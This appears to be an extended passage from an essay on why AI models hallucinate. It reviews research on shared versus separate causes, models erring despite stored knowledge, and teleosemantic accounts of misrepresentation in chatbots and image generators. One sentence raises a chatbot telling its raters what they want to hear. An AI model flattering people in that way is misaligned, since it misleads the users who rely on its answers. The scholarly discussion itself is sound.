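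The closest existing proof is in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Suppose a robot can safely pass a post on the left or the right. The model turns a random input z into a movement, and a small change in z changes the movement only slightly. If some values of z send the robot left and others send it right, some value in between must produce a forbidden movement, such as driving into the post. The paper proves that a whole range of values does this, so the probability of a forbidden movement is above zero.

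A continuous image generator might similarly produce faulty pictures between separate groups of good ones. But we can't tell from the lemma how large the probability is, and it could be tiny. This kind of failure also has a different cause from the birthday error. The robot would face the same problem even if its designers had unlimited data and knew every safe movement, because the problem comes from the shape of the safe region. If extra fingers arise this way, missing information doesn't cause them.

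*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) argues more broadly, though without a theorem, that any generative model of complex, structured data will sometimes hallucinate. The space of possible outputs is so large that no training set can settle which parts of it are realistic, and a model that generalises must produce outputs in regions that the data barely constrain. The paper adds that generative models often capture nearby relationships better than distant ones. This is consistent with pictures of hands in which each finger looks convincing but there is one too many. The argument covers both text and pictures, but it is so general that it predicts only that errors will occur, not which ones or how often.

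### Shared roots in the data

In *Review of Hallucination Understanding in Large Language and Vision Models*, Ho, Liang and Tao (2025) look for causes common to text and image hallucinations. They put both in one framework and link them to mechanisms at different stages of a model's development and use. They conclude that hallucinations often stem from "predictable patterns in data distributions and inherited biases", and hope that understanding these causes will lead to remedies that do more than treat symptoms.

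Tracing hallucinations to training data supports a common cause only in a loose sense, because almost everything a model does depends on that data, including its correct answers. The data can also cause errors in opposite ways. A chatbot invents a birthday because the date is missing from its data, whereas a captioning model may mention a refrigerator that isn't in the picture because so many kitchens in its data have one. More examples of the correct birthday would help the chatbot, but more pictures of ordinary kitchens might make the captioning error worse. An engineer who knew only that both errors come from the data would therefore not know what data to collect.

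Other surveys put less weight on data. *ReactBench* (2026), which tests models that take images as input, lists causes at four levels:

- The training data contain misleading co-occurrences and noisy pairs of images and text.
- The language model can overpower a weaker image encoder.
- The training objective rewards predicting the next token.
- The model pays less attention to the image as its answer gets longer.

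*Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) also attributes hallucinations to data, training and use, and argues that these causes compound, as when gaps in the data combine with an unstable way of picking tokens. *HIDE and Seek* (2025) concludes that hallucinations come from interactions among data, architecture and inference rather than from a single source. Some causes cannot arise in a text-only model. *The Curse of Multi-Modalities*, a study of models that process language, images and sound, attributes hallucinations to spurious correlations between the kinds of input and overreliance on one of them.

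### The objection that the architecture is to blame

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, agree that hallucinations in language models have a single cause but disagree with Kalai and colleagues about what it is. They blame the *transformer*, the neural network design behind most language models. In their view, a transformer learns which tokens go together but has no access to the things the words refer to, so where the training data are sparse, it produces text that merely sounds right. They argue that it has no internal state that corresponds to not knowing, so rewarding "I don't know" answers can change the model's style but not remove the cause of hallucination.

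Part of Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument is closer to Kalai and colleagues' than they suggest. Kalai and colleagues first argue that pretraining produces errors regardless of how benchmarks are scored, especially about facts that rarely appear in the data. Ackermann and Emanuilov leave this out when they describe the opposing view as attributing hallucination only to bad incentives. The two sides disagree about whether a model can learn to abstain at the right times.

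Ackermann and Emanuilov claim that a transformer cannot decline to answer because it must always produce a continuation. But that continuation can be "I don't know". In Kalai and colleagues' test, GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions, while o4-mini declined only 2.6%. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to write such phrases, but they consider this just another verbal habit, triggered by cues in the prompt.

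GPT-5-mini's habit of declining questions was related to what it knew, because declining made its remaining answers more accurate. It was right on about 43% of the questions it answered when it could decline. With a prompt stating that only correct answers would earn credit, it answered nearly everything and was right about 22% of the time. So it had mostly declined questions that it would have got wrong. Better grading could strengthen this kind of signal, whether or not we call it knowledge of its own ignorance.

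Their experimental evidence comes from a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks a model's answer against a structured database and blocks any answer it cannot confirm. On two datasets, one about American rivers and one about philosophers, every answer that passed was correct. But a filter that passes only what an accurate database confirms will have this result whatever caused the errors, so the result is evidence about a remedy rather than a cause. The perfect score also doesn't account for correct answers that the filter blocked.

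Their report that models still gave false answers after prompting and fine-tuning them to abstain is more relevant. It is evidence against the view that better incentives would eliminate hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues' argument requires only that better incentives reduce them.

The transformer does not seem to be essential either. Kalai and colleagues' theorem does not assume one, and the trigram models that made the mistakes about "her mind" and "his mind" were much older than the transformer. An explanation based only on the transformer would not cover errors in models built differently.

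The two sides also differ on whether hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues say it is not, because models can abstain. In the preprint they describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply that this proves their point, since the database and the calculator are the kind of outside help they recommend.

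*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that enough training data can make the probability of a hallucination as small as anyone likes, although the amount needed may be huge. The paper accepts an earlier result that hallucinations occur on infinitely many inputs, but its proof shows that calling them "inevitable" can mislead.

Ackermann and Emanuilov identify a limit of the incentive argument. Rewarding abstention helps only if something in the model distinguishes the answers it is likely to get wrong. If a model's internal activations contain no sign of uncertainty when it makes the persistent errors that Kim and colleagues found, the model would have little basis for learning when to abstain under a new grading scheme.

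## The view that they are several kinds of error

Kalai and colleagues apply one theorem to very different errors, but they explain a wrong birthday and a wrong letter count separately. Researchers who would split hallucination into several categories think these separate explanations matter more than the theorem. Their best evidence comes from models that give a wrong answer to a question they can answer correctly in other circumstances. Ignorance can't explain such an error, and it may need a different remedy from a guess about a birthday the model never saw.

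Since any two errors differ in some way, the splitters also need a standard for deciding which differences matter.

### When to split a category

In 1991 the philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that many natural categories are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism causes them to. A member can lack a few of the properties and still belong. Because of this mechanism, someone who observes some of the properties can expect the others. De Canson's *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* applies this to medicine. A disease's symptoms, biological signs, response to treatment and prognosis go together because one malfunction in the body produces them all.

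On this account, we should split a category if two mechanisms underlie it, and merge two categories if they share one. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, give psychiatric examples. If two mechanisms produced schizophrenia, psychiatrists should recognise two disorders, and if a single mechanism produced both major and minor depression, they should recognise one.

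Neuroscientists have divided memory into kinds in this way. In the 1950s, surgeons treated the epilepsy of a patient known as H.M. by removing the hippocampus from both sides of his brain. Afterwards he could not form lasting memories of facts or events, but he could still learn new skills. From his case and later animal studies, researchers concluded that memory for facts and events depends on different mechanisms from memory for skills.

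*Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (Craver, 2004) describes limits to the rule. A mouse contains many independent mechanisms, but nobody concludes that "mouse" is several categories. One kidney can fail without the other, yet both filter blood in the same way. Craver thinks the rule suits activities, such as remembering, better than objects, such as mice. Even then, the activities should also differ in their circumstances or history to count as separate kinds. Hallucinating is an activity, so the rule could apply to it.

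Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, adds that where one mechanism ends, and whether two mechanisms count as the same type, depends partly on the purpose of the inquiry. Onishi and Serpico mention late syphilis, in which one infection can damage the body through different mechanisms. Someone trying to prevent syphilis can think of it as one disease, but a doctor managing the late damage has to know whether it is in the heart or the brain.

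Kalai and colleagues could therefore be right that training and grading cause most hallucinations, even if the finished model produces them through several mechanisms. People who design benchmarks would then care mainly about the shared cause, and engineers repairing a deployed model would care about the separate mechanisms.

### Factuality and faithfulness

The best-known division comes from Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2023. They thought the older distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic errors was too closely tied to tasks with a source document, whereas people ask chatbots about anything. They proposed two main categories:

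- *Factuality hallucinations* conflict with real-world facts or cannot be verified. In their examples, a model credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone, and claims that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed.
- *Faithfulness hallucinations* depart from the user's instructions, from the text supplied or from the model's own reasoning. One model is told to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish and replies that the capital is Paris. Another correctly reduces an equation to 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

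An evaluator can use the division to decide what to check an output against, but it doesn't identify a mechanism. In Liu and colleagues' terms, it mostly separates two choices of reference world, and one sentence can be wrong in both. Apple's alert about Luke Littler, for example, contradicted the BBC's article and was also false about the world. Huang and colleagues attribute factual contradictions to problems in how a model captures, stores and expresses knowledge, which suggests that one category contains several mechanisms. They group the causes of hallucination by stage (data, training and use) rather than by category.

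There is still some reason to expect a real difference, because outside information would help a model get Adam Kalai's birthday right but would not have helped with the Littler alert, where the software already had the article. But some factual errors occur even when the model has the information stored in its weights, and those may have more in common with the Littler alert than with the birthday error.

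Longer taxonomies are even less closely tied to mechanisms. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists fabricated information, temporal disorientation, defamation, legal inaccuracies and errors in computer code, among others. An invented court ruling that accuses a real lawyer of fraud would fit at least three of these headings. Testers can use such a list as a checklist, but finding the right heading for an error does little to show how to fix it.

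### Errors made despite knowing the answer

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) divides factual errors by whether the model has the correct answer stored. The researchers tested three small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, on two sets of short factual questions. Each model answered every question six times, once with its most likely answer and five times with some randomness. The researchers counted a fact as known to the model if all six answers were correct, and as unknown if none was. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, about 66% of the facts counted as known and about 30% as unknown. On the harder Natural Questions set, the figures were roughly 32% and 63%.

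The researchers then repeated the questions each model had answered correctly, but changed the surrounding prompt. In one version they told the model to be accurate, in another they imitated a hesitant user, and in a third they described a weak student called Bob who only needed to pass a test. Between 4% and 14% of the answers became wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it switched to the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

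To test whether the two groups of errors differ, Simhi and colleagues used *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it answers. They computed the vector from the average difference between activations on correct and incorrect answers. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help mainly where the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made even though the model had the answer, but only 5% to 7% of those made when it didn't.

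This supports the division, but the evidence is less independent than it might seem. The researchers had selected the errors made despite knowledge because changing the prompt turned a right answer into a wrong one. It is therefore not surprising that changing the activations sometimes restored the right answer, which could happen even if knowledge were a matter of degree. Fewer than 6% of the questions received between one and five correct answers, which suggests two separate groups. But the sampling settings exaggerated the gap by making each model's most likely answer come up even more often than its probabilities implied.

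The same wrong answer can also belong to different groups in different models. Even on questions whose answers both models in a pair knew, their errors overlapped by only 9% to 16%. Sorting these errors therefore requires testing what each model knows, because a benchmark cannot sort them from the question and answer alone.

Simhi and colleagues further divided the errors made despite knowledge by how certain the model was, using three measures of certainty. The model was highly certain in between 9% and 43% of these errors, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. The confident errors were also more consistent across prompts. When certainty was measured by the probability of the answer's first token, Mistral's confident errors on Natural Questions overlapped by about 41% on average between any two prompts, compared with 14% for randomly chosen errors.

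Methods that make a model abstain when it is uncertain worked well on hallucinations overall but much worse on confident errors. Prompting methods, such as asking the model to reflect on its answer, did worst. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, did better, and training it on a higher proportion of confident errors improved it slightly. So the activations contained some information about the error even when the output probabilities did not.

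### Where knowledge begins

Newer models have stored most of the facts that researchers usually test. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact and asking it to finish the sentence or answer a question. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without the passage. Two of these questions asked about the fact in reverse, because a model that can name the club where Oasis played their first gig may fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

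Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they could not reliably recall 25% to 33%. Across models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the two failures need different remedies. Larger models and more data help with facts that a model has not stored, while reasoning and changes to post-training help with facts that it has stored but cannot recall.

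Their test makes recall failures easier to find than storage failures. A model counted as having stored a fact if it succeeded at at least one of the two tasks that used the passage, but it counted as knowing the fact only if it succeeded on all four questions. Wikipedia is also a common source of training data. The results provide little evidence about facts like Adam Kalai's birthday, for which Kalai and colleagues' argument about rare facts may still be right.

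Kim and colleagues require less evidence of knowledge. If the model answers correctly even once, under any wording or setting, they call the original error a *semantic illusion*. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People often answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. If the error persists across all wordings and settings and the model never admits uncertainty, Kim and colleagues call it a *confabulation* and infer that the fact is probably missing or inaccessible.

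In a re-evaluation of 14 published methods, those designed to correct errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. But this is partly true by definition, since an error counts as a semantic illusion only if a change of wording or settings can correct it. Some of these corrections may also be lucky guesses, since only 13% to 17% of rephrasings produced the right answer for the typical semantic illusion. Testing more rephrasings can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so a confabulation may just be an error for which nobody has found the right wording.

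The three research groups can disagree about a single error. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly six times out of six but completes the matching Wikipedia sentence correctly. Simhi and colleagues would say the model lacks the fact, while Calderon and colleagues would say it has the fact but cannot recall it. Kim and colleagues would first try other wordings of the question.

Craver thinks this kind of choice depends on the purpose of the inquiry. For example, someone deciding whether to retrain a model needs to know whether the model stores the fact, while someone writing prompts needs to know whether an ordinary question will retrieve it.

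### Knowing both facts and choosing the wrong answer

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues directly tested whether missing knowledge explains a set of errors. For their test, Scientist QA, they paired scientists with very similar Wikipedia profiles. Google's Gemini then wrote a description that fitted both scientists in each pair, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. The models had to name the right scientist without searching the web.

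In one example, a model must choose whether a description fits Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi. The person described is a physicist and university teacher who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. The last detail rules out Einstein, but the model may still choose him because it associates him so strongly with the theory.

The researchers also asked each model two separate questions about the deciding fact, one for each scientist. If the model got both right and still named the wrong scientist, it had probably failed to use what it knew. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little reasoning, named the wrong scientist on 699 of the 2,925 questions, or 23.9%. It had answered both separate questions correctly in 60.7% of those errors and got both wrong in only 1.3%. Across eight settings of models from four companies, the share of errors in which the model had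 answered both correctly ranged from 36% to 80%.

So hallucination is not always caused by missing knowledge. Knowledge still mattered, because Claude erred on 19% of the questions for which it knew both facts and on 40% of the others. The 60.7% figure is not an estimate for chatbots in general, because Hu and colleagues designed the questions to be confusing and made the models choose between two names. They did not study open-ended fabrication or the failure to abstain, so the result doesn't apply to the birthday error.

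Extra reasoning helped Claude most where it knew the facts. With more reasoning, the errors it made despite knowing both facts fell from 424 to 66, and its other errors fell from 275 to 116. The comparison is rough, because reasoning also helped it answer more of the separate questions. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' full profiles in the prompt, the low-reasoning version made only five errors. An engineer who can always supply the right document therefore has little need to know whether the model lacked a fact or failed to use it.

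Hu and colleagues think that associations common in the training data overpower the deciding detail, though they did not measure how often those associations occurred. A simple preference for famous names does not explain the errors, because every model erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. The researchers suggest that the associations are more specific, such as between a scientist and a particular award or institution.

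They tested models on 500 questions about everyday decisions and found similar errors, at rates ranging from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. In one of their examples of the problem, a person wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there.

The prompt contains the information needed for these decisions, so the errors resemble faithfulness errors more than factual ones. If the same kind of shortcut causes both these errors and the Scientist QA errors, sorting errors by mechanism gives different groups than sorting them by factuality and faithfulness. Choosing Einstein would be grouped with recommending a walk to the car wash rather than with inventing a birthday.

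### A kind with subtypes or a list

People who see hallucination as one kind of error can accept all these results, because cases of any one kind differ in some ways. Hu and colleagues themselves write that hallucinations in translation, summarisation and text generated from data reflect "a common failure mode", in which plausible language is not well enough grounded in evidence or knowledge. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* uses one definition for text, images, video and audio.

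Someone who thinks hallucination is one failure could also propose a common mechanism. Perhaps a model always combines its prior with evidence from its memory and the prompt, and hallucinates when the evidence is too weak to correct the prior. For an unseen birthday there is no evidence, so the date comes from the prior alone. For Einstein and Fermi there is evidence, but the prior outweighs it. On this view, ignorance and failed recall are two ends of one scale, and the steering results show only that errors near one end are easier to correct.

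Calling hallucination a single kind of error with subtypes only redescribes the errors unless learning about one subtype helps researchers predict something about the others.

One test would be to find a component inside a model that affects both invented birthdays and summaries that contradict their source. Changing it should reduce both errors but leave spelling mistakes and wrong sums about as common as before. The last condition matters because a generally better model makes fewer errors of every sort. Another test would be to train a detector on one subtype and see whether it works on the rest. Simhi and colleagues did this on a small scale and found that a probe trained on errors from one style of prompt worked almost as well on errors from other styles. This suggests that the errors a model makes despite knowing the answer have something in common. But they did not test whether the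 probe also detected errors made from ignorance.

The case that hallucination is several kinds of error would be strongest if researchers could remove each kind separately. One intervention would have to stop a model from inventing facts without making its summaries more faithful, and another would have to make its summaries more faithful without reducing invented facts. A single intervention that helps one group of errors more than the other, as steering did, is weaker evidence, because mild and severe cases of the same disease can also respond differently to a drug.

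The experiments by Simhi, Calderon and Kim and their colleagues all used short factual questions with no source text to follow. They support splitting factual fabrication by what the model knows, but separating fabrication from faithfulness errors depends on other evidence, including studies of individual neurons and probes.

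## Which of these errors are misrepresentations on a teleosemantic account

Researchers who look for hallucination inside a model need a way to tell when an internal state is wrong. A state that becomes active when a prompt describes Albert Einstein may represent Einstein. If it sometimes also becomes active for Enrico Fermi, either the model has confused the two or the state represents both. Philosophers have argued over the same problem in people and animals since the 1980s. Their best-known solution is *teleosemantics*, the theory that what a state means depends on its function.

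### How a state can be wrong

A *misrepresentation* is a state or signal whose content is inaccurate. If a state's content were simply whatever causes it, misrepresentation would be impossible, a difficulty philosophers call the *disjunction problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives an example. Cats usually cause Joan's belief that a cat is nearby, but one day a small fox causes it. Her belief would then mean "a cat or a small fox is nearby", which is true. Any other animal that fooled her would extend the meaning in the same way, so her belief could never be false.

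Many methods for interpreting neural networks look for correlations, so they face the same problem. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for interpretability researchers, describes a network whose "horse" activations sometimes respond to a cow at night. A researcher who relied on correlation alone would conclude that the activations meant "a horse, or a cow at night", and so could never show that the network had made a mistake.

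Teleosemantics starts from functions instead. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only the pumping explains why we have hearts. Pumping is the heart's *proper function*, and a stopped heart still has that function even though it no longer performs it. Similarly, if Joan's brain state exists because it carried information about cats, then it represents cats, and it misrepresents when a fox triggers it. On most versions of the theory, both natural selection and learning can create functions, so training might create them in a neural network.

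Functions can be ambiguous, however. In 1986 the philosopher Fred Dretske discussed ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets guide them down to sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. If the magnets' function is to indicate low-oxygen sediment, they have misrepresented its location. But if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked correctly. Evolution seems to have favoured both functions, because the bacteria found the sediment by following the field.

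### The frog and the pellet

The standard example of this ambiguity is a frog. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which in the wild are often flies. A frog may also snap at a lead pellet rolled past it. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the frog's visual signal means.

Ruth Millikan works out what a signal means from the mechanism that uses it. The frog's prey-catching system survived in evolution because it fed frogs, and it normally did so only when the signal coincided with food. On her theory, the signal means that there is frog food here now, so a signal triggered by the pellet is false. In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau applies similar reasoning to monkeys that climb trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. On his account, a call is true in the circumstances where the monkeys' response would help them survive, so the call that sends them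 up trees means that there is a leopard.

On Karen Neander's theory, the frog's signal means that something small, dark and moving is present, because that is what its visual system responds to. The system cannot detect nutrition, so evolution cannot have favoured it for doing so. The pellet is small, dark and moving, so the frog has not misrepresented it, even though the pellet does not feed it.

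Other philosophers have proposed that the frog's signal means "small, dark, moving frog food" or simply "fly". Daniel Dennett thought it harmless if no fact settled which was correct. In AI, however, the choice of content determines whether a chatbot makes an error when it tells its raters what they want to hear.

Neander's theory still allows for misrepresentation. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. Its visual signal is false because nothing small and dark caused it. Millikan would say that this frog and the healthy frog that snaps at a pellet both misrepresent, but only the damaged frog malfunctions. The healthy frog's visual system is working as evolution shaped it, in unlucky conditions.

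A system that works properly may even misrepresent often. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that an animal's predator detector should produce many false alarms, because a needless escape does less harm than being eaten. Likewise, a chatbot that guesses at birthdays may be working as it was trained to, if its developers give no credit for abstaining when they grade its answers.

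The AI counterpart of the damaged frog would be a model whose weights were corrupted during copying. Neither the birthday error nor the Littler alert requires such damage. DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday resemble the healthy frog's mistake, because the model's training had probably given it no evidence of the date. Bad luck explains the Littler alert less well, since summarising software is meant to handle ordinary news stories. But a system can have a function that it has never learned to perform reliably, so the alert could be a malfunction even if the software was undamaged.

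### What training selects for

To apply teleosemantics to a language model, we must ask which of the model's effects explain why training produced its internal states. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, finds different answers for pretraining and post-training. Pretraining does not depend on whether the most probable continuation of a text is true, so it does not select against that continuation when it is false.

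Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that, for a short while, hardly anyone hears about it. A model trained before the move still outputs "Warsaw". That is the wrong answer to a question about Poland, but it remains a correct prediction of what people will write after "the capital city of Poland is".

If DeepSeek-V3 had only been through pretraining, its answer of 3 July would not be an error by this standard. Pretraining scores only the model's probabilities for the possible dates, and the falsehood appears later, when the software picks one. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, which suggests that it never had an internal state with the content "Kalai was born on 3 July". A model that had learned a wrong date from a web page would probably repeat that date, and would be a better candidate for misrepresentation.

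The Littler alert is different even if we judge the model only on how well it predicts text. Headlines usually match their articles, so "wins the championship" is an unlikely headline for a story about a semi-final. A model that gave it a high probability predicted badly. However, its mistake would be about which words tend to follow such an article, not about who won at darts.

Post-training can introduce another standard. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a simplified case in which human judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one. Developers then adjust the model to make the preferred answers more probable. Some internal states survive this process because they carry information about the world that helps produce true answers. Their function then includes representing the world, and a false answer can be a misrepresentation even if it is fluent and probable.

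On this account, a model that often hallucinates can still have states about the real world, because training gives those states a standard of correctness that the model can fail to meet. A false answer is a misrepresentation only if such a standard applies to it.

Real raters don't always prefer the truth, because they don't always know it. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues that pretrained states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. If human belief is the standard, "Warsaw" would remain correct until the raters heard about Kraków. Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, cites evidence that the myth that people use only 10% of their brains appears in texts much more often than the truth does. If the raters believed the myth too, a model that repeated it would meet the standards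 of both prediction and human belief.

A rater's approval is a proxy for truth, much as an object's size and darkness are a frog's proxy for food. But pellets don't nourish frogs, whereas a convincing falsehood can earn a model as much reward as a true statement. It is therefore harder to argue that a chatbot's function is to state truths than that a frog's is to catch food, unless the raters check the answers. If they look up every answer, a false one loses reward because it is false.

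One model could therefore have different functions for different subjects. Training might select for true answers about arithmetic, where graders can check every answer, but only for plausible ones about the birthdays of little-known people. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a restriction of this kind, since they apply their argument at least to subjects where raters emphasised factual accuracy. An invented birthday, the standard example of a factual fabrication, is thus one of the less certain cases of misrepresentation.

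We could also judge a chatbot's output by what its readers do with it, as in Papineau's monkey example. Someone who read the alert and congratulated Littler on his title would have acted appropriately only if he had won it. But Millikan requires the sender and receiver of a signal to have adapted to each other through selection or learning. Pretraining involves no such readers, so this argument also depends on post-training.

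### What the sixth finger gets wrong

An image generator could have at least three functions, and each gives a different verdict on the six-fingered hand.

If an image generator's function is to match the prompt, then a picture of someone waving a six-fingered hand succeeds when the prompt asked only for a person waving. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, a model that learns which captions belong to which images and that several image generators have used to interpret prompts. They find no clear standard of success in its training beyond this matching. They doubt that CLIP represents the world at all, even though, unlike a text-only chatbot, it was trained on photographs.

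If an image generator's function is to produce images that look realistic, a sixth finger is a failure. But it isn't obviously a misrepresentation, because a thing can fail to look right without having any content. For example, a fishing lure that looks nothing like a fly may catch no fish, but it doesn't misrepresent flies.

The third possibility is that the generator's function is to depict things as they are. A system trained to illustrate anatomy books, with doctors rejecting every inaccurate drawing, might have this function. If it does, a hand it draws with six fingers misrepresents human hands. A general-purpose generator probably does not have this function if its raters only choose the more attractive of two pictures, although those raters might well reject extra fingers.

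Diffusion models complicate this because the network's estimate of the noise in a picture can itself be right or wrong. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp* mentions a denoising network that receives a noisy picture of a cow at night and cleans it up as if it showed a horse, so the network is wrong about an actual picture.

When the software generates a new image, there is no original picture to recover. The network's estimate can still be wrong, because the score function of real pictures has a definite value for every noisy image. A wrong estimate would then misrepresent how real pictures are distributed, rather than any particular person's hand.

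If we judge only by the first stage of training, the sixth finger is a clearer failure than the wrong birthday. The birthday was about as good a prediction as the data allowed. A six-fingered hand lies outside the *support*, the set of outputs with non-negligible probability under the true data distribution, and the training pictures contained plenty of evidence against it. Yet the birthday is the better candidate for a misrepresentation, because the sentence is about a real person and so there is a fact it can get wrong.

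| Error | What training selected for | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong birthday | Predicting text | No error, if the model had no evidence about the date |
| Wrong birthday | What raters believe | Unclear, since few raters know the date |
| Wrong birthday | Truth | Misrepresents the world |
| Littler alert | Predicting text | A poor prediction, but not an error about darts |
| Littler alert | What raters believe | Misrepresents, if raters had read the article |
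| Littler alert | Faithfulness to the article | Misrepresents the article |
| Six-fingered hand | Matching the prompt | No error |
| Six-fingered hand | Looking realistic | Fails at its function, but need not misrepresent |
| Six-fingered hand | Depicting real hands | Misrepresents human anatomy |

### Whether language models have these functions

All these verdicts assume that training can give a model's states functions concerning the world. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) argues that pretraining alone cannot. Suppose developers trained a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose words referred to nothing. The model would probably still learn to predict the next token and to produce new text in the same style. Success at prediction therefore doesn't require a connection to the world.

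Grindrod also doubts that post-training supplies the connection. He argues that it is a relatively marginal procedure and isn't what makes these models impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how well a system performs and whether its states have content are separate questions. Some very simple animals have states with content, and a complex system could produce impressive output without having any. This reply seems right, since a short period of training could introduce a new standard of success without adding much ability. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do, which weakens the premise that it is marginal.

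They also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining is sometimes enough. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only to predict moves in written records of Othello games, without being given the rules or shown a board. Researchers found that its activations nevertheless encoded whether each square was empty or held a piece belonging to the current player or the opponent. When they altered the encoding of a square, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Keeping track of the board helped the model predict moves, so training would tend to select for it. But Othello has a few strict rules, and ordinary text does not, so the argument may apply only to limited subjects.

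Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) are more confident. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they argue that a language model's activations refer to objects in the world and can be true or false, and that the leading theories of representation support this. Part of their evidence is that probes can recover facts about the world from these activations.

Probes alone cannot settle what a model represents, because they detect correlations and so raise the disjunction problem again. Williams describes experiments in which words for similar colours produced similar activations. The model might represent colours, or it might represent only patterns of word use, since people use the words for similar colours in similar ways. Williams thinks researchers need to show that the match with real colours, and not just with the words, explains the model's success at its task. He thinks text-only models might pass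 this test, but he doesn't claim that anyone has shown they do.

Critics think that language models have the wrong kind of history. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that these models learn to predict tokens throughout training, so any beliefs they had would be about statistical correlations between tokens. This overlooks Williams's distinction between the two stages of training, which get their feedback from different sources. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) takes the raters into account but argues that the model merely borrows their connection to the world. In his view, teleosemantics became credible through its application to animals that had to feed and flee, and it loses its force when the selection is for suitable language.

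Borrowing doesn't in itself seem to rule out misrepresentation. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never handled enriched uranium and know of it only through others. Those people can still have false beliefs about it. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* raises the more serious difficulty that the raters' beliefs, rather than the facts, may explain the selection.

Even if the critics are right, "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July" is still a false English sentence. Grindrod treats the meaning of words and the content of mental states as separate problems, so a sentence could be false without any false mental state behind it. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp* compares this with an error in Wikipedia, which misrepresents the world only because people read it as being about the world.

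### Functions without a history

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model that, by an extraordinary coincidence, has exactly the same weights as a trained one. They conclude that its states have no content because it has no history of selection, even though it would answer every question in the same way as the trained model. A wrong birthday would therefore be a misrepresentation only in the trained model. This consequence of basing content on history is awkward for anyone trying to repair a model, because the same change to the weights would correct the error in both.

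Most supporters of teleosemantics accept consequences of this kind. *The dilemma of ahistorical teleosemantics* (Hundertmark 2024) says that the overwhelming majority base functions on history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes dropping history for AI systems, because people make and use them for a purpose. It introduces *deployment functions*, which come from what designers, deployers and users intend a system to do. A chatbot that a company offers to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training rewarded only token prediction.

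A component can have such a function even if the engineers don't understand it. Ancient Roman concrete lasted well in seawater partly because minerals in it formed tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but the minerals had the function of forming them because that was how the concrete did its job. An activation inside a chatbot could likewise have the function of carrying information about birthdays if that is how the chatbot answers questions about them, and it would misrepresent when it failed to do so.

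This gives simpler verdicts on the running examples. The birthday and the alert both fail to do what people use the systems for, whatever their training selected for. The verdict on the hand depends on whether the user wanted an anatomical illustration or a cheerful picture.

But a system can have several users with conflicting purposes. Someone might use DeepSeek-V3 to fill in the profiles of fake social media accounts, where any plausible birthday will do. The same guess could then serve that user and fail another, so the number of misrepresentations a model produces would depend partly on who uses it.

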